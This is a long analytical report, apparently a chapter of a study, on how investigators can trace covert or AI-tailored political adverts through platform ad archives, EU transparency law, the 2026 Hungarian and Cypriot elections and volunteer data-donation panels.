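Suppose the committee from the invented example moves from text messages to Facebook. It has a model write 5,000 adverts about the hospital, taxes and so on, each for a different group of a few hundred voters, and spends $50 on each advert. If it uploads them as 5,000 separate adverts, the archive will contain 5,000 entries with the same page and, if the committee declares its funding honestly, the same funding line. An investigator can retrieve them all by searching for the page. A keyword search could miss some, since adverts about the hospital closure may not use the word "hospital".

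If the 5,000 adverts were created six seconds apart throughout one night, a script must have uploaded them, though a mail merge would leave the same trace. Meta blocks new political adverts in the last week of an American campaign, but adverts that have already had one impression can keep running. The committee would have to show each of the 5,000 adverts to at least one person before the deadline, so a cluster of start dates just before it would be another sign of bulk production.

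The campaign's spending would be harder to work out. Each of the 5,000 entries would show spending of under $100, so the total could be anything up to $500,000. If the committee had spent its $250,000 on a single advert, the entry would have given a range of $200,000 to $500,000. Brady and Islam used the midpoint of each range, which is reasonable for a large and varied collection. For this campaign, the method gives 5,000 × $50 = $250,000, which is correct only because the invented committee happened to spend an average of $50 per advert. If it had spent $15 on each, the method would have overstated the total more than threefold. Meta's Ad Library Report, which adds up each page's political spending, would be a better source for the total.

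An investigator looking for tailoring could sort the texts by theme and check whether each theme reached a different sort of person. Software makes the sorting feasible. Brady and Islam converted each advert into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped adverts with similar numbers, and had a language model name each group's topic. Their procedure placed 4,510 adverts in 73 groups and left many others unplaced. It first discarded any advert nearly identical to another, which is sensible for a survey of topics but would remove much of the evidence in a search for variants.

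The comparison could reveal broad differences between audiences. If, in the same state, the hospital adverts went mostly to people over 65 and the tax adverts mostly to people under 45, theme and age are related. But the platform's delivery algorithm might have produced that pattern even if the committee had chosen the same broad audience for every advert. The comparison would not show finer tailoring. Two adverts for women aged 45 to 54 in Ohio, one written for nurses and one for teachers, would have the same values for age, gender and region. The wording might mention night shifts or marking, and the estimated audience might be small, but no field would confirm that the people who saw the first advert were nurses.

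The committee could also load several texts into each advert and let Meta's system choose between them for each viewer. The archive entry would list all the texts but give only one spending range, one impression range and one breakdown by age, gender and region for the whole advert. An investigator could tell that the variants existed but not who saw each one. It would also be unclear whether the tailoring was the committee's work, since Meta's system made the choice.

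So the archive would document well what the committee published and the name under which it paid. It would give some reason to suspect tailoring, and a list of texts to compare with messages collected from recipients. It would show almost nothing about the use of AI unless the adverts contained realistic fake images or sound and the committee admitted it.

### Adverts that Meta does not recognise as political

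All this assumes that the advert is in the archive. Advertisers have to declare their own political adverts, and Meta reviews the rest, mostly automatically. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) describes three possible outcomes for an undeclared advert. If Facebook catches it before it runs, it never enters the archive. If Facebook catches it later, it stops the advert and archives it with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, so the public never learns who paid. If Facebook misses it, the advert disappears from the archive when it stops running. Meta's *Ad Library Tools* describes an exception for adverts shown in the EU, which the company keeps for a year after their last impression.

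Le Pochat and colleagues measured how often each kind of error happened. Between July 2020 and February 2021 they collected the adverts of 215,030 Facebook pages, about once a day, while the adverts were still running. This gave them 4.2 million political adverts and 29.6 million others, including some that the archive would later drop. They then looked at the undeclared adverts that Facebook had to judge for itself.

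Within 14 days, Facebook flagged as political 72,678 adverts that their advertisers had not declared as such. The researchers checked a sample of the American ones by hand and judged that 55% were not political; one was a Las Vegas car dealer's advert for new models. If the same rate held worldwide, 32,487 of the flagged adverts were political. Facebook missed another 116,963 undeclared adverts from pages that were plainly political, such as those of parties and candidates. Precision, the share of flagged adverts that were political, was therefore 32,487 / 72,678 = 0.45. Recall, the share of undeclared political adverts that Facebook caught, was 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22.

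The archive held most of the political adverts in the study because most advertisers declared theirs. Facebook missed 116,963, or less than 3%, but the share varied widely by country. Among plainly political pages, it missed 0.85% of adverts in the United States and up to 45% in some other countries.

For a covert operator, though, 0.22 may be too generous. The researchers counted misses only on plainly political pages that had appeared at least once in Facebook's reports on political advertising, so their sample excluded any operator who never declared an advert and never got caught. Even pages with many violations could keep running new adverts for long periods, including while Facebook had suspended political advertising in the United States after the 2020 election.

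Running many variants might make an operator easier to catch. If Facebook caught each undeclared advert with a probability of 0.22, and each decision were independent, the chance of 20 adverts all escaping would be 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%. Among thousands of variants, some would almost surely end up in the archive, where an investigator could use them to find the page. The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because adverts from one page resemble one another, and a model could rewrite whatever the system flags until it passes. Even so, the risk of detection rises with the number of adverts a campaign needs to hide.

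The audit describes Facebook's enforcement five to six years ago, and Meta's systems have probably changed a good deal since. Researchers can't repeat the audit from the archive because the missed adverts are no longer there, so they have to collect adverts continuously during a campaign.

### Google, TikTok and X

Google's archive shows how an advert was targeted more directly than Meta's does, partly because Google allows less targeting. According to Google Cloud, advertisers can choose the audience of an election advert only by age, gender, general location and context (the kind of page or video around the advert). Google publishes these choices with the advert and the number of people who saw it, and keeps the record for seven years. An American campaign could not upload a voter file and aim an election advert at the people in it, so the invented committee's tailored adverts would have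 to be much cruder on Google.

Google's archive has a narrower scope than Meta's, which also covers social issues. In the United States, Google requires verification for adverts that mention a candidate, an office-holder, a party or a ballot measure, so an advert that criticises a hospital closure without mentioning any of these could fall outside the archive. Coverage also varies by country. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, notes that bulk access in Britain is limited to political adverts. Google does not sell political adverts in Brazil and has stopped selling them in the EU, where it deleted its archive of old ones.

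TikTok has banned political advertising since 2019, so any political advert in its archive got past the ban. The archive exists largely because of the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms and search engines used each month by at least about 10% of the EU's population to publish a searchable archive of adverts. Each entry must include the advert's content, who paid for it and the main criteria for choosing its audience, and must stay in the archive for a year after the advert last ran. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Act does not require an archive to record whether an AI model produced an advert.

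In May 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's archive broke these rules. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on 5 December 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reproduces the terms. TikTok must show each advert in full as users saw it, update the archive within 24 hours, and publish the targeting criteria the advertiser selected alongside the gender, age group and country of the people reached. An investigator could then compare the targeting chosen for a single advert with the audience it reached, which Meta's American entries do not allow. TikTok's deadlines ran from two to twelve months, with the last in December 2026, and the commitments bind it for five years.

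X refused to settle, and on the same day the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Agence Europe reported that €35 million of this was for the advertising archive. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission found that X's archive was not searchable, reliable or open to automated queries. The Commission did not publish the decision, but Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026.

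*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that users of X's ad archive could search only by picking one EU country, one advertiser from a list and a period of time. They could not search by an advert's wording, its targeting or who had paid for it. The tool would be tolerable for an investigator who already suspects a particular advertiser, as with the Commission's own adverts on X in 2023, but useless for discovering an unknown one. Every report, even an empty one, also took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, because the tool always had the browser check for a result 100 times at two-second intervals. Checking one advertiser in all 27 member states would take an hour and a half of waiting.

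The most serious gap in X's archive was missing adverts. A French research institute, the Institut des Systèmes Complexes, checked the archive for adverts that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them. The Commission's own research supported the result. The figure covers adverts of every kind, so the share for political ones could be higher or lower. The archive probably lost adverts from deleted or suspended accounts. If so, covert campaigns are likely to be overrepresented among the missing adverts, because X suspends accounts for breaking its rules and covert operators have good reason to delete theirs.

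X has been slow to repair its archive. The duty has applied to it since August 2023, and the Commission opened its case that December. In July 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan in which X promises better search, faster responses, more information about each advert and automated access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Users will also be able to filter adverts by content and targeting criteria, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because its auditing provisions were weak. Many of the adverts missing from 2023 and 2024 probably cannot be recovered,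 whatever X improves.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), and the EU said it would defend the fine. A victory for X would annul the decision on which the action plan rests. In other cases, no company has so far secured a lasting suspension of the archive duty while challenging it. Peers records that the Court of Justice overturned a temporary exemption Amazon had won from publishing information about its advertisers, and that several pornography sites failed to get an exemption.

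The duty to keep an ad archive is also spreading to new kinds of service. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Reddit and Roblox to its list of platforms. X's obligations began four months after its designation, so on the same timetable ChatGPT's would begin around the end of 2026. OpenAI would then have to archive any adverts it shows beside ChatGPT's answers in the EU, but not the answers themselves.

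## Europe after Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

The DSA's archive duty covers all adverts. For political ones, the TTPA also requires disclosure of the source of the money and how the advertiser chose its audience. By the time the TTPA took full effect, on 10 October 2025, neither Google nor Meta was selling political adverts in the EU. Researchers who followed the Hungarian and Cypriot elections of 2026 still found thousands of political adverts on the platforms, mostly from buyers who had not declared them as political.

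### What the TTPA requires

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 3 counts a message as political advertising if it comes from a political actor or is "liable and designed to influence the outcome of an election or referendum". The definition covers messages sent "by any means" and work that a party does in-house, but not politicians' purely private or commercial messages.

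The system depends on the buyer's declaration. Under Article 7, whoever buys an advert must tell the seller whether it is political and supply the sponsor's details. The buyer is responsible for the truth of the declaration, and the seller has to demand a correction only if it is "manifestly erroneous". In the last three months before a vote, Article 5(2) allows a seller to serve only a sponsor "who declares itself to be" an EU citizen, a permanent resident with the right to vote in that election, or an EU-based organisation that nobody outside the EU ultimately controls. A foreign operator could get past this rule by making a false declaration, which would then be on record.

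Article 11 requires each advert to carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, states whether the advertiser used targeting, and leads to a transparency notice. Under Article 12, the notice must include, among other things, who paid, how much, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU. The publisher must keep every version of the notice for seven years, the same period as for vendors' records.

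The online magazine Social Europe's *Transparency Notice* names the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament as both sponsor and payer of a campaign, puts the price at €14,800 of public money from within the EU, and reports no targeting. An investigator could identify who was behind the campaign within a minute. But the notice covers eight months of "varying advertising boxes" and newsletter placements without reproducing the wording of any of them, so it would be little help for comparing variants.

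For online adverts, Article 18 of the TTPA lets advertisers use personal data to target people only if "the controller collected the personal data from the data subject", which rules out bought lists, and only if each person has explicitly agreed to the use of their data for political advertising. Advertisers may not profile people with sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion. The Berlin authority reprimanded four German parties for using presumed political opinions without consent, but under the TTPA consent would not have made this lawful. The preamble extends the ban to inferences about a person's beliefs "regardless of whether that categorisation is true".

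If the invented committee moved its campaign online and into the EU, using the voter list it had bought would break the law, whatever its messages contained. Parties may still email newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive".

Article 19 comes closest to an AI disclosure rule. Advertisers who target people must disclose the groups they aimed at, the kinds of data they used, whom they included and excluded, and why, as well as "whether an artificial intelligence system has been used to target or deliver" the advert. They do not have to disclose under this article whether a model wrote it. A sponsor could argue that its own script chose the recipients and the model only wrote the text, so no AI system did any targeting. The newsletter exception weakens this argument, because it treats choosing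 a person's message much like choosing the person.

The TTPA also requires advertisers to keep "records on the use of such techniques", which could include the voter file and perhaps the prompts. It sets no retention period for these records, though advertisers must keep their general targeting policy for seven years. An investigator who arrives late could rely on the targeting summary in the notice but not on the records behind it.

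### Why the platforms left, and what happened to the record

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and completed it on 22 September 2025, according to *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026). Meta announced on 25 July 2025 that it would also withdraw, and stopped selling political ads on 6 October. Both companies argued that the EU's law on political advertising made such ads too complex to run. Meta cited "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties", as SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports, and complained that the limits on targeting would make ads less effective.

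Who Targets Me, the group behind the browser extension that German viewers installed in 2021, gives a more specific explanation in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*. It thinks Meta cannot guarantee that sensitive data plays no part in deciding who sees an advert. If so, the delivery algorithm might break Article 18 even when an advertiser chooses the broadest possible audience. The group adds that Meta would have to run different systems for political and other adverts, with no clear line between the two.

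Who Targets Me criticises both the EU and Meta. It thinks the EU should have kept to transparency and the verification of advertisers, and it calls Meta "slippery and cowardly" for claiming to welcome regulation and then announcing its withdrawal only 75 days before the law took full effect. Its main objection is that a ban removes the advertisers Meta has already verified, while people who hide their purpose can carry on. The state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026 partly supports this objection. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), the parties spent effectively nothing on digital adverts, and a few hundred adverts mentioning parties still got through Meta's ban. Few of these came from official campaigns, though they also reached few people.

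AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) disputes that a ban protects voters from microtargeting. It reports that, across more than 113 elections, the median share of an election's advertising budget spent on adverts with three or more targeting criteria was about 7%. Most advertisers used one criterion, typically location. This weakens the argument that a ban benefits the public, but Meta's legal problem would remain even if advertisers did no targeting of their own.

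When Google left the market, it deleted its public records of seven years of European political advertising. EDMO BELUX had led a study of political advertising on Meta and Google in fifteen EU countries during the 2024 European elections, and nobody could now repeat the Google part from those records. Google also moved 60–70% of the adverts it had once labelled political into other categories, according to *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief for the European Commission by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a rights group in Berlin. When Google stops an advert for breaking its ban on political advertising, it removes the advert from its public archive. The archive has no keyword search, so a researcher has to know the advertiser already and save the advert while it is running.

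Meta merged its European archive of political adverts into its general one, where adverts that break the ban remain visible. If Meta fails to recognise an advert as political, the archive omits the spending and targeting details that it shows for adverts labelled political.

Under the TTPA, publishers other than the platforms are supposed to fill in their own notices, and early results from the Netherlands were poor. An AlgoSoc analysis of 65 campaigns, based on the notices advertisers filed for the Dutch election of autumn 2025, found that only 43 stated which media they had used. The three largest campaigns that left this out had spent more than €3.2 million in total, including €2.4 million by D66, the biggest spender. Most notices also lacked the targeting details that the law requires.

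### Hungary, April 2026

Hungary was the first big test. In the first nine months of 2025, the ruling party, Fidesz, and its allies spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta, or 87% of all political advertising there, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). The Budapest institute could calculate this because the platforms labelled the adverts and published the spending. After the withdrawal, the institute and the fact-checking site Lakmusz had to choose which pages to monitor and count the adverts themselves.

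| Advertiser | Period | Adverts | Share Meta had classed as political | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting the justice minister, Bence Tuzson | 9 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 1,257 | 4% | Liberties, March brief |
| 14 Fidesz candidates | January 2026 | 181 | 10% | SEE Check |
| 20 Fidesz pages | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 456 | 31% on 13 February, 71% on 16 February | Liberties, March brief |
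| National Resistance Movement (NEM) | 6 October 2025 to late March 2026 | 183 | 84% | Liberties, April brief |
| "Kutyakalandok" page | 20 February to 10 April 2026 | 121 | 100% | Voltsichina and colleagues |

The percentages depend heavily on when someone checked the archive, so they do not fairly rank how well Meta dealt with each advertiser. Meta reclassified about 180 of the Fidesz pages' 456 adverts within three days in February. The archive shows only the current label, not when Meta added it, and Voltsichina and colleagues saw labels appear on adverts that had already stopped running. Someone who opens the archive after the election may therefore see adverts marked as political and conclude that Meta enforced its ban, even if most of the intended audience saw them before Meta labelled them.

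The 84% for NEM has to be read with this in mind. NEM is a campaign group with links to Megafon, a pro-Fidesz influencer organisation. Liberties' April brief of the same title (2026) reports that NEM launched 183 political adverts after Meta's ban began, and that Meta classed most of them as political only after many had reached large audiences. Political Capital put the spending at at least 73 million forints, about €200,000. When Meta removed an advert, NEM often submitted it again with small changes. It ran 15 versions of one AI-generated video, which showed an invented telephone call between the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and the president of the European Commission. NEM made these versions to get past a filter, so their number is not evidence that it tailored them to different viewers.

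The candidates were more discreet, and Meta did not flag 162 of the 181 adverts that 14 Fidesz candidates ran in January. Most of these 162 avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government projects or the candidate's own image. The pages promoting Tuzson looked like lifestyle, entertainment or local news outlets. Under Article 3, an advert on behalf of a candidate counts as political even if it does not mention the vote. Meta judged each advert by its content, so it missed many that it would have caught with a list of candidates. Liberties notes that the English version of Meta's policy covers any advert by or about a candidate, whereas the Hungarian version can be read as covering only those meant to influence an election.

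A Facebook profile called "Spingler Károly" shows how little identifying information a buyer needed. It was created on 30 March 2026, less than two weeks before the vote, with a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days it had spent more than 1.89 million forints (about €5,000) on at least 34 adverts promoting pro-government messages and opposing Magyar's party, TISZA. Meta removed many of them, but Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users had seen them. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so this figure probably adds together each advert's audience and counts many users more than once. The photograph is weak evidence of a Russian operator because anyone could have copied it.

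Voltsichina and colleagues studied four anonymous pages in more detail. Together the pages ran 662 adverts, all aiming AI-generated videos at the same five municipalities in Tuzson's constituency, Pest 5, which has about 76,000 registered voters. Two pages spread fear of war in terms close to the government's own campaign. The other two posed as supporters of small opposition parties while attacking TISZA's candidate, and the parties denied any connection. One of these, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), promoted the joke party MKKP with cartoon-style videos. The researchers infer that its purpose was to split the opposition vote and help the Fidesz candidate, who lost to TISZA's.

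Kutyakalandok had only five videos but ran them as 121 adverts, with up to 17 for the same video at once. In 111 of 116 cases (96%), the page replaced an advert that ended with another for the same video on the same day or the next. Voltsichina and colleagues take this as deliberate evasion. It is not always clear from the archive whether Meta removed an advert or its paid period ran out, and an advertiser who bought many short runs would produce a similar pattern. But evasion is the better explanation, because Meta classed all 121 adverts as political and an ordinary advertiser has little reason to run 17 copies of one video. Either way, Meta did not link the copies or act against the page as a whole.

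An investigator has to prove three claims, and the four pages left good evidence for one and part of another. The researchers could see that the videos were synthetic, although the archive does not record whether Meta had shown viewers an AI label. They could also see that the adverts were targeted by place. Nobody has shown that the pages gave different voters in those towns different messages according to their personal data, so this evidence does not establish that the adverts were AI-personalised. Nobody has identified the operators. Several identical videos appeared on two of the pages, which suggests a connection, but Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim a common origin. By 4 August 2026 three of the pages had gone and the fourth had lost all its content.

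Political Capital also reported 15 adverts to Google that were substantially the same as ones Meta had already removed. Google did not reply in writing or remove any of them.

Hungary had no authority that might have demanded the advertisers' records, although the TTPA requires every member state to appoint one and to set penalties. In January 2026 Mérték, a Hungarian media policy group, published the justice ministry's reply to its questions about this, in which the ministry said it "does not process data" on the matter. Taken literally, the reply shows only that the ministry held no information, but Liberties read it as proof that no work was under way. In April Liberties reported that Hungary had gone through the whole campaign without a working authority. The minister responsible was Tuzson, whose constituency had the country's most closely studied adverts.

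### Cyprus, May 2026

The Hungarian researchers began with advertisers they already suspected. In Cyprus, which voted on 24 May, Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou of the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) began instead with the official list of all 753 candidates. They searched the Meta, Google and TikTok archives for adverts that named a candidate or party, starting from the date the TTPA took effect, and used machine learning to monitor the results. They could not get the data they needed from X. Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that the work took two people about a month each.

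Researchers found at least 2,457 political adverts that had passed Meta's checks, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. One candidate was still advertising after 19 violations. TikTok also bans political adverts, but they found 887 there from 67 advertisers, covering all 15 registered parties. On Google they found one advertiser, with 15 adverts filed under headings such as "Arts & Entertainment".

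The researchers credit Google's low number to its checks on advertisers' identity, and they may well be right, since Google verifies the account while Meta mainly judges the content. But Google deletes the adverts it stops, so a search of its archive would also find few if the company had caught many after they ran. Meta's count of 2,457 is a minimum, because a search for names would miss adverts that name nobody, such as the Hungarian war videos.

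Before the researchers intervened, Meta had removed fewer than 1% of the adverts while they were running, and TikTok had removed one advert in about 220 days. The researchers then met both companies through an EU system for urgent election complaints. Within 30 hours of the meeting with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared in its archive, 172 times the previous record for a single day. TikTok removed 631 adverts within five days of its own meeting. The jump is strong evidence that the companies could recognise these adverts once given a list, and that doubt about whether the adverts were political did not cause the earlier inaction.

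Sirivianos and Andreou also identified five anonymous operations that together ran more than 450 adverts, according to MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections*. One operation spread invented opinion polls in the last days before the vote, when Cypriot law forbids publishing any polls. Some operators opened replacement accounts after a platform acted against them. As in Hungary, the archives revealed the operations but not who ran them.

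### The European repository

To address the problem of scattered and disappearing archives, Article 13 of the TTPA requires the European Commission to build a single public repository of all online political adverts published in the EU or aimed at its citizens and residents, with their transparency notices. The largest platforms must supply each advert as soon as it is published, and smaller online publishers must do so within 72 hours. Entries must stay available for seven years after the advert last ran.

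The repository is not yet in full use. The Commission adopted the technical rules on 9 April 2026, three days before the Hungarian vote, and opened a pilot on 12 October, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Publishers take part voluntarily. They will not have to use the repository until it officially opens, and the Commission had not set a date for that, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). In January, Liberties' *Feedback on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) had warned that the draft rules promised only to announce the opening "sufficiently in advance", which could let large platforms delay it indefinitely.

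Once the repository opens, an investigator should be able to search across publishers for an advert's sponsor, whoever controls or paid the sponsor, the amount paid, the source of the money, the dates and the wider campaign. Each entry will also show whether the advertiser used personal data for targeting and whether an AI system did any of the targeting or delivery. Like the notices, it will not show whether a model wrote the advert.

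The repository's value for investigating covert campaigns depends on what it holds about adverts that platforms have removed. Article 13(3) is encouraging because it requires a publisher that takes down an advert to "continue to provide access to the information required by Article 12(1)", meaning the notice, for seven years. Article 13(6) includes this in the information the public should be able to reach through the repository. But the duty does not cover the advert's wording or video, and a DSA rule still keeps the content, sponsor and payer of a removed advert out of a platform's own archive. A researcher could therefore find evidence that an advert existed but no copy of it.

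Undeclared adverts are harder still because the sponsor supplies most of a notice, and a sponsor who hid the advert's purpose will have supplied nothing. A platform that bans political adverts might also deny that it is a political advertising publisher and so owes a notice. Liberties argues that a company is a publisher if it shows such an advert and takes money for it, however briefly the advert ran. The wording of the TTPA favours this view, since the exception in Article 3 is for online services provided "without consideration", and Meta charged for the Hungarian adverts. A platform could answer that Article 7 makes the buyer responsible for a false declaration. Liberties asked the Commission in January to settle the point. A week after the Commission adopted the technical rules, Liberties was still asking for a repository that covers adverts platforms remove, reject or reclassify.

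The Commission has another opportunity to address the platforms' own archives, through guidelines on the ad archives that the DSA requires. It asked for evidence for these guidelines on 4 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Meta has a one-year limit for ordinary EU adverts in its archive. The adverts promoting Tuzson that it never classed as political began in October 2025, so the earliest would already have started to disappear.

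## Collecting messages from recipients and testing whether they were tailored

When a platform drops an advert from its archive, the people who saw it may hold the only copies. Their copies also show who received which wording, which no public archive records. Researchers can ask volunteers to pass on the messages they receive (data donation). They can also run a sock-puppet audit, in which they create fake accounts that differ in one trait and record what each account receives.

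### What a volunteer's browser records

The Australian Ad Observatory, a project of the automated decision-making research centre ADM+S, has collected Facebook adverts since October 2021. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A volunteer installs an extension in a desktop browser and answers questions on subjects such as age, income, education and politics. While the volunteer scrolls through Facebook, the extension records each advert's wording, images and time of appearance, along with Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?", which lists some of the interests the advertiser targeted. These records go into a shared database with the volunteer's demographic categories but not their name. Software then reads the words inside images and recognises logos, so that researchers can sort the adverts by topic.

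Finding the adverts is the step most likely to fail. The Brazilian browser extension in *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) searches the page's code for the word "Sponsored" ("Patrocinado" in Portuguese) and misses adverts that appear during videos. In September 2017 the American newsroom ProPublica released an extension that used a trained classifier to decide which adverts were political, then automatically clicked Facebook's button explaining why the user was seeing them. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) reports that 91% of the adverts in ProPublica's data had some geographic targeting and 92% had targeting by age or gender. Facebook's explanations are useful because they come from the advertiser's settings, which American archive entries omit, but they reveal only part of the targeting.

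Researchers at New York University (NYU) later took over ProPublica's tool, and in March 2020 launched their own, Ad Observer, which also covered YouTube. Ad Observer had about 16,000 users by August 2021, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). The researchers' public website, the Ad Observatory, took most of its data from Facebook's archive and added the targeting information that volunteers had donated.

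The Who Targets Me extension, which German viewers installed in 2021, recognises political adverts by checking the advertiser against lists for more than 50 countries. It would miss adverts from a page created two weeks before a vote, like one in the Hungarian campaign, until somebody added the page to the list. Volunteers can optionally give their age, gender, rough location and left-right position. Adverts collected from someone who leaves the profile blank are of little use in testing for tailoring.

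None of these extensions can record what appears inside a phone app. Who Targets Me has decided against monitoring phones, which it considers too intrusive or too much work for the volunteer. *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025) describes a phone app that Australian researchers built for their 2025 federal election, which captures adverts on the screen and ignores everything else. The project paid its 100 or so participants. They supplied more than 22,000 adverts, according to *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (ADM+S, 2026). Only 2% of the adverts on Instagram, 5% on Facebook and almost none on TikTok were political. Even at Facebook's rate, the whole collection would hold only about 1,100 political adverts from all sponsors combined.

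### Facebook's objections and the cost to volunteers

In 2019 Facebook blocked ProPublica's extension from collecting targeting information. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of the NYU researchers. Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) reported that the company accused them of "unauthorized scraping". Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reported that Facebook said the researchers' extension had collected data including usernames and links to user profiles.

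Laura Edelson, who led the NYU project, told The Markup that the names in question belonged to advertisers, whose pages are public. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* supports this, reporting that the extension read only what was inside an advert's frame. Facebook had also cited a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, replied in a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

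Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts but left the extension itself alone. Losing the accounts cut the researchers off from the Ad Library, so the public website and the tools they had built for journalists and civil society groups stopped working. A project that depends on a platform for part of its data can lose everything it publishes without its volunteers noticing.

Obstruction can also look like an ordinary gap in the data. A third of the Australian volunteers never donated an advert, apparently because Facebook showed them a different version of its page, on which the extension could not detect adverts. Angus and colleagues do not know why Facebook did this. If a volunteer's record contains no political adverts, an investigator should check that it contains commercial ones, because an empty record may only mean that the extension failed.

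Facebook's motives aside, donated adverts do expose the people who donate them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to guess the traits of 891 of the Australian volunteers using only the adverts they had seen, more than 435,000 sightings in all. It got gender right for about 75% of them and party preference for about 40%. Random guesses weighted by national figures would have got about 20% of party preferences right. Guesses based on the panel's own politics would have been harder to beat, so the 40% may overstate how much the adverts revealed. Still, removing names does not make such a collection anonymous. A malicious extension posing as an ad blocker could gather the same material.

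Who Targets Me stores each person's adverts under an anonymous key and lets volunteers delete them. This protection is a problem for legal cases, which usually require a named person. When noyb looked for complainants in Germany, it asked volunteers to submit an email address with their targeting data, and promised to delete the data of anyone it could not use as a complainant.

### The chance of catching a message

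Suppose a panel of volunteers makes up a share *s* of the electorate, and a message reaches *k* people. If panel membership is unrelated to who receives the message, each recipient is outside the panel with probability 1 − *s*. All *k* are outside it with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one volunteer receives the message is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Germany had roughly 60 million voters in 2021, and the television programme had data from 17,451 users, so *s* was about 0.029%.

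| People who receive the message | Chance that at least one volunteer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 2,400 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

Proving that a campaign told different groups contradictory things requires collecting both versions of the message. *'Dark ads' challenge truth and our democracy* (Angus and Andrejevic, 2025) describes a committee linked to Elon Musk that told Arab-American voters that Kamala Harris was a firm ally of Israel, and told Jewish voters that she supported Palestine. If each version of such a pair had reached 1,000 Germans, the panel would have had about a 6% chance of catching both (0.25 × 0.25).

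Recruiting more volunteers is impractical when audiences are tiny. For an even chance of catching a message sent to five people, a panel would need about 13% of the electorate, or nearly eight million Germans. But a campaign that writes to everyone separately produces many messages to find. If a sponsor showed 50,000 Germans one individually written advert each, the panel could expect to collect about 50,000 × 0.029% ≈ 15 of them. It would be very unlikely to hold any particular advert but would almost certainly hold some. The difficulty would then be recognising that 15 different texts came from one campaign.

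These figures assume that each volunteer's extension records every message the volunteer sees. If it recorded only half, because the rest appeared on a phone, the chance of capturing a message sent to 1,000 people would fall from 25% to about 14%. In Australia, the observatory had 2,012 volunteers by March 2023. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of eligible voters in 2022 at about 17.2 million. If we count only the two-thirds of volunteers who managed to donate, the same chance in Australia is about 7.5%.

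Self-selection matters more than any of this. Most of the Australian volunteers seem to have joined after coverage by the ABC, the public broadcaster, and they resembled its digital news audience: older, left-leaning and more often graduates. Women under 45 and people in rural areas were underrepresented. In Chen and colleagues' results, only 3% of the volunteers supported the party with the most support in the national figures.

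The share *s* therefore differs from group to group. Suppose the German panel had a fifth of its average coverage among rural conservatives and five times its average among young city-dwellers who watch satire. A message to 1,000 of the rural conservatives would have a 6% chance of reaching a volunteer, and a message to 1,000 of the city-dwellers a 77% chance, compared with the overall figure of 25%. If the panel found nothing aimed at rural conservatives, that would be almost no evidence that no such message existed, since the panel would miss a message to 1,000 of them 94% of the time.

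Volunteers may also be people campaigns avoid. Who Targets Me tells its users that they may see no political adverts if they live in a safe seat or have firm party loyalties, because parties spend money on people they might persuade. Someone who installs a tool to monitor political advertising probably has firmer views than most.

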